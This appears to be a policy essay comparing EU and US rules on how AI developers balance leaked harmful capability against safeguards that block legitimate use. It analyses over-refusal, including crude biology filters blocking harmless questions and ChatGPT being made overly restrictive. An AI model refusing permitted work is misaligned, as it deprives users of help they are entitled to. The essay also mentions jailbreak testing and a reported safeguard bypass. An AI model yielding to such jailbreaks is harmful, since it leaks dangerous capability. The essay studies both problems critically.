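Laws on AI safety mostly let the developer choose the balance. The EU requires providers of the most advanced models to set their own limits on risk and justify them. California, New York and Illinois mainly require large developers to publish how they manage risk and to follow what they publish. None of these laws sets a maximum error rate for a safeguard or requires a developer to measure how much legitimate use the safeguard blocks. Two EU laws written for other purposes come closer to imposing such requirements.

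| Rule | Leakage | Collateral loss |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developers set risk limits, justify them to the regulator and test their safeguards | No duty to measure it; a recital encourages precise methods |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Large developers publish their approach and follow it; Illinois adds audits | Developers publish general restrictions on use |
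| US executive order of June 2026 | Developers can volunteer models for government testing | Agencies help defenders get access to AI tools |
| EU Digital Services Act | Online services report the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation | The same report, plus decisions reversed on appeal |
| EU data protection law | Extraction of personal data must be very unlikely if a model is to count as anonymous | No general limit |

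### The EU's risk acceptance criteria

The AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must test them (including by attacking them), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act doesn't define how much risk may remain. It exempts many open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk.

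Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called its safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, a provider must take four steps:

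1. Define measurable tiers of capability for each major risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached.
2. Explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify this.
3. Apply these risk acceptance criteria with a safety margin.
4. Release the model only if the risk is acceptable, and otherwise add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model, then assess it again.

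The provider can describe its risk estimate with a word such as "moderate" instead of a probability. It must test whether its safeguards withstand jailbreaks and tell the EU's AI Office how risky the model is with and without those safeguards. Regulators should therefore learn something about how much harmful capability leaks, but the public may see only a summary.

The Code's safety margin is broader than the band of harmless requests that Anthropic deliberately blocks. It allows for errors anywhere in the risk assessment, such as abilities that testers failed to bring out or safeguards that attackers later get around. A provider could create this margin by blocking more requests, admitting fewer users or monitoring users more closely.

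The chapter addresses collateral loss in one of its recitals, which explain its aims. The recital encourages developers to reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and acknowledges that this takes more technical effort than a blunter method. The provider must tell the AI Office which topics its model should refuse, but does not have to report how many harmless requests the model refuses as a result.

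The procedure therefore treats the two errors unequally. In the running example, the model answers 5 attacks under the looser setting and 1 under the stricter setting, which blocks 330,000 more harmless requests. A provider could choose either if it showed that the remaining risk was acceptable. The chapter would require it to justify answering the 5 attacks, but not blocking the 330,000 extra requests. A provider might also have to update its report to the AI Office before loosening a classifier, if the change seriously weakened its case that the risk was acceptable, but it normally wouldn't have to do so before tightening one.

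A provider could try to count over-blocking as a systemic risk, since the chapter lists freedom of expression and information among the things to consider when identifying such risks. But the provider would have to conclude that its own refusals had a significant effect across the EU market, which few providers are likely to do.

The Code has no separate risk limit for open-weight models, but some of its requirements are harder for their providers to meet. Safeguards must be robust enough for the way the provider distributes the model, and the chapter gives fine-tuning as an example of an attack they should withstand. Refusals that anyone can train away would do little to meet this standard. The chapter also mentions withholding the weights at first as a possible safeguard. A provider doesn't have to protect a model against theft if a more capable one is already available to download. This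 exemption resembles the argument from marginal risk, but it applies only to theft. The provider must still decide whether the risk of misuse is acceptable.

### EU enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission can also order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model. However, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions, which it has held with providers since 2025, and may use its formal powers if the discussions aren't enough.

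The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered a case involving OpenAI and Anthropic. In late November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents. The early cases therefore concern things that went wrong rather than legitimate uses that safeguards blocked.

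The EU AI Office could investigate both leaked harmful capability and lost legitimate use. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and demand access through an API. The experts could then send the same harmful and harmless requests to every provider and compare the results.

Companies had very different starting points. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared the Code's requirement for risk limits with companies' own policies. It listed policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. DeepSeek has since published its tiers for releasing weights.

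### What three US states make developers publish

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, although SB 315's main duties start a year later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws share one template. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of their duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

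New York's law illustrates how little this transparency covers error rates. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a large developer must explain how it decides whether a model is dangerously capable, how it applies safeguards, and how it reviews whether they are adequate before release. It must also summarize its assessment of catastrophic risk with each new model, but it doesn't have to publish a miss rate or a false positive rate.

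The requirement that comes closest to addressing lost legitimate use is that developers list general restrictions on a model's use. A developer could meet this requirement by stating that its model doesn't help with advanced virology, without disclosing how many students' homework questions it also blocks.

New York can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. This makes published promises more credible but discourages precise ones, because it is easier to show that a developer broke a promise to catch 99% of attacks than a promise to have "appropriate safeguards". The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer could break this rule by falsely claiming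 that its safeguards are as strong as before. Falsely claiming that they rarely block honest users probably wouldn't break it, but might break consumer protection law.

New York's law treats uplift more strictly than many developers do. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people can already find in a similar form, but only from "a source other than a foundation model". Anthropic argued that a reported bypass of Fable 5 did little harm because rival models could find the same software flaws. Help from rival models doesn't count under New York's exclusion, so developers can't use each other's leakage to qualify for it.

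Starting in 2028, Illinois adds annual independent audits of whether large developers comply with their duties. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that a developer must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years. If the developer's framework sets no limit on false positives, an unreasonably strict classifier could pass the audit.

These requirements could change. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that the RAISE Act lets a new state office make further rules. The office might use this power to ask for more specific figures. Federal standards could also replace some of Illinois's requirements, but only if they are at least substantially equivalent on incident reports, risk reduction and audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

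### US federal guidance and testing

The federal government has relied mainly on voluntary measures. In January 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a second draft of its guidance on misuse risk. NIST advises developers to plan how to keep misuse risk acceptable, test models before release, and compare the help a model gives with the help existing tools give. The draft doesn't set a numerical limit for either leaked harmful capability or lost legitimate use.

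NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models and safeguards. In September 2025, the center reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models it tested. These figures measure leakage but not how much legitimate use each model's caution prevented. Anthropic says the center endorsed both the old and new safeguards on Fable 5, but a general endorsement of both can't show whether the new version's extra false positives were worthwhile.

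The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, sets up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The order says it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing.

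The order also indirectly addresses the collateral loss to defenders who can't use a strong model. It directs agencies to help organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate, but it doesn't call for measuring the loss.

Ten days later the government used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so developers can still be compelled under a voluntary framework. Before the models returned, Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. Early access to the safeguards would let officials measure leakage and false positives before the public is affected. Anthropic also called for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers.

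### A law that asks for error rates

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated content moderation, and the largest platforms must break these down by language. This is useful because a good overall average can hide poor accuracy in Maltese or Latvian. Platforms must also give users reasons for removing their content, let them appeal, and report how many decisions they reversed.

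The Act doesn't set a maximum error rate or specify which type of error a service should report. In an invented example, a platform's software removes a million posts, users appeal 20,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 5,000. The share of removals that were wrong is 0.5% if every unappealed removal was correct, but 25% if the appealed removals were typical of all removals. Neither figure is a false positive rate, which would require the number of harmless posts the software examined, and neither measures how many harmful posts it missed.

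The Act was written for content that users share online, so it doesn't clearly cover a chatbot's refusal to answer a question. But it shows that lawmakers can require companies to report moderation errors without choosing an operating point for them. It also lets users challenge a wrong decision, while none of the AI safety laws above lets them challenge a blocked request.

### Personal data and the right to erasure

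EU data protection law comes closest to limiting leakage, although it concerns personal data rather than dangerous knowledge. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, issued an opinion on when an AI model counts as anonymous. The likelihood of someone extracting personal data from the model and the likelihood of the model revealing such data in answer to a question must both be insignificant. Regulators should consider every method people are reasonably likely to use, as well as who has access to the model, since a model anyone can download is exposed to more attackers than one only a company's employees can use.

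This is a qualitative version of the Neyman–Pearson approach, because it caps leakage but doesn't limit collateral loss. A developer can't justify calling a model anonymous by arguing that removing more data would make it less useful. A model that misses the standard isn't automatically illegal, but data protection law still applies to it, including people's right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, such as when a company had no lawful basis for using the data.

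Deleting a person's records from a training set doesn't remove what a finished model has memorized. To remove it, the developer can retrain the model without those records, which is expensive, or try unlearning. When unlearning hazardous knowledge, a developer can stop once further forgetting would do more harm than good. But a person's right to erasure still applies even if unlearning harms the model, so the developer has less freedom to stop early. The law makes exceptions, for example for freedom of expression and some research, and regulators must respond proportionately. In serious cases, the European Data Protection Board says, regulators could order a developer to delete the model itself.

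After unlearning, rounding a model's parameters, which developers routinely do, can bring back many of the forgotten answers, so it would be hard to argue that nobody is reasonably likely to recover them. Unlearning one person's data can also damage related facts that other users need.

A hosted provider can filter its model's answers instead. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 over false statements ChatGPT made about him. A name filter erases nothing from the model, and it also blocks answers to harmless questions about other people with the same name. Users who run an open-weight model themselves can leave the filter out.

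### Do liability and enforcement cause over-blocking?

Critics of strict rules argue that developers will block too much because they face legal consequences for leaked harmful capability but not for lost legitimate use. Someone harmed by an attack can try to sue the developer, and a regulator can fine it or force it to withdraw a model, but a virologist who is refused help with legitimate work usually has no legal claim.

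The expected-cost rule shows how this could distort the choice. Suppose answering a misuse request does society 10,000 times as much harm as a wrong block, so the best threshold is about 0.01%. If fines and lawsuits make the developer pay for half the harm from misuse, and lost customers make it pay for a tenth of the harm from wrong blocks, its ratio is 50,000 to 1 and it will prefer a threshold of 0.002%, five times as strict. If it pays for only 1% of the harm from misuse and half the harm from wrong blocks, its ratio is 200 to 1 and it will prefer about 0.5%, 50 times as loose.

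The government's action against Fable 5 is the clearest evidence that enforcement leads to stricter settings. Anthropic described the software flaws that prompted the action as minor and already known, but it lost nearly three weeks of sales and brought the model back with a stricter classifier. A developer who saw this would have good reason to widen its own safety margin.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a similar change in October 2025. He said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health problems, which made it less useful to many people without them. He also announced that OpenAI planned to relax the restrictions. Two months earlier, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide had sued OpenAI. The lawsuit may have contributed to the restrictions, but publicity and concern for users would have pushed the company in the same direction.

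Fines alone are a weaker explanation. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company it counts as a large developer. The EU's 3% fine is a much stronger incentive, but it would cover only a tiny part of the damage from a pandemic. No developer could pay for the rest. The law may therefore make developers too careless about the worst harms unless regulators act before those harms happen.

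Legal pressure also can't explain why companies facing the same laws choose such different settings. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged Fable 5's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. Anthropic chose these filters before the government intervened, mainly because of the model's capabilities and the company's own view of the risk.

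### Does competition push the other way?

Customers can stop using a model that refuses too much, so competition should make developers reduce false positives. The same article reports that shortly after launch, Fable 5 sent the question "What is protein?" to a weaker model, but it soon began to answer normally. Anthropic also loosened its biology classifier within two months. The timing is consistent with commercial pressure, although Anthropic had always planned to refine the classifier.

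Competition may also make developers accept more leakage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI says it would first check that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause shows that OpenAI expected such pressure, but not that it has ever lowered its standards in response.

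Competition can also increase over-blocking. A company in a hurry to release a model can save time by using a crude filter that blocks legitimate questions too, as Anthropic did for biology on Fable 5.

Both pressures are therefore real, but they affect different users. A company notices when programmers and people with everyday health questions leave, because there are many of them. It is less likely to notice losing professional virologists, who are few and whose questions are among the most likely to alarm a regulator. Anthropic's August update to Fable 5 followed this pattern, helping people with everyday health questions much more than it helped virologists.
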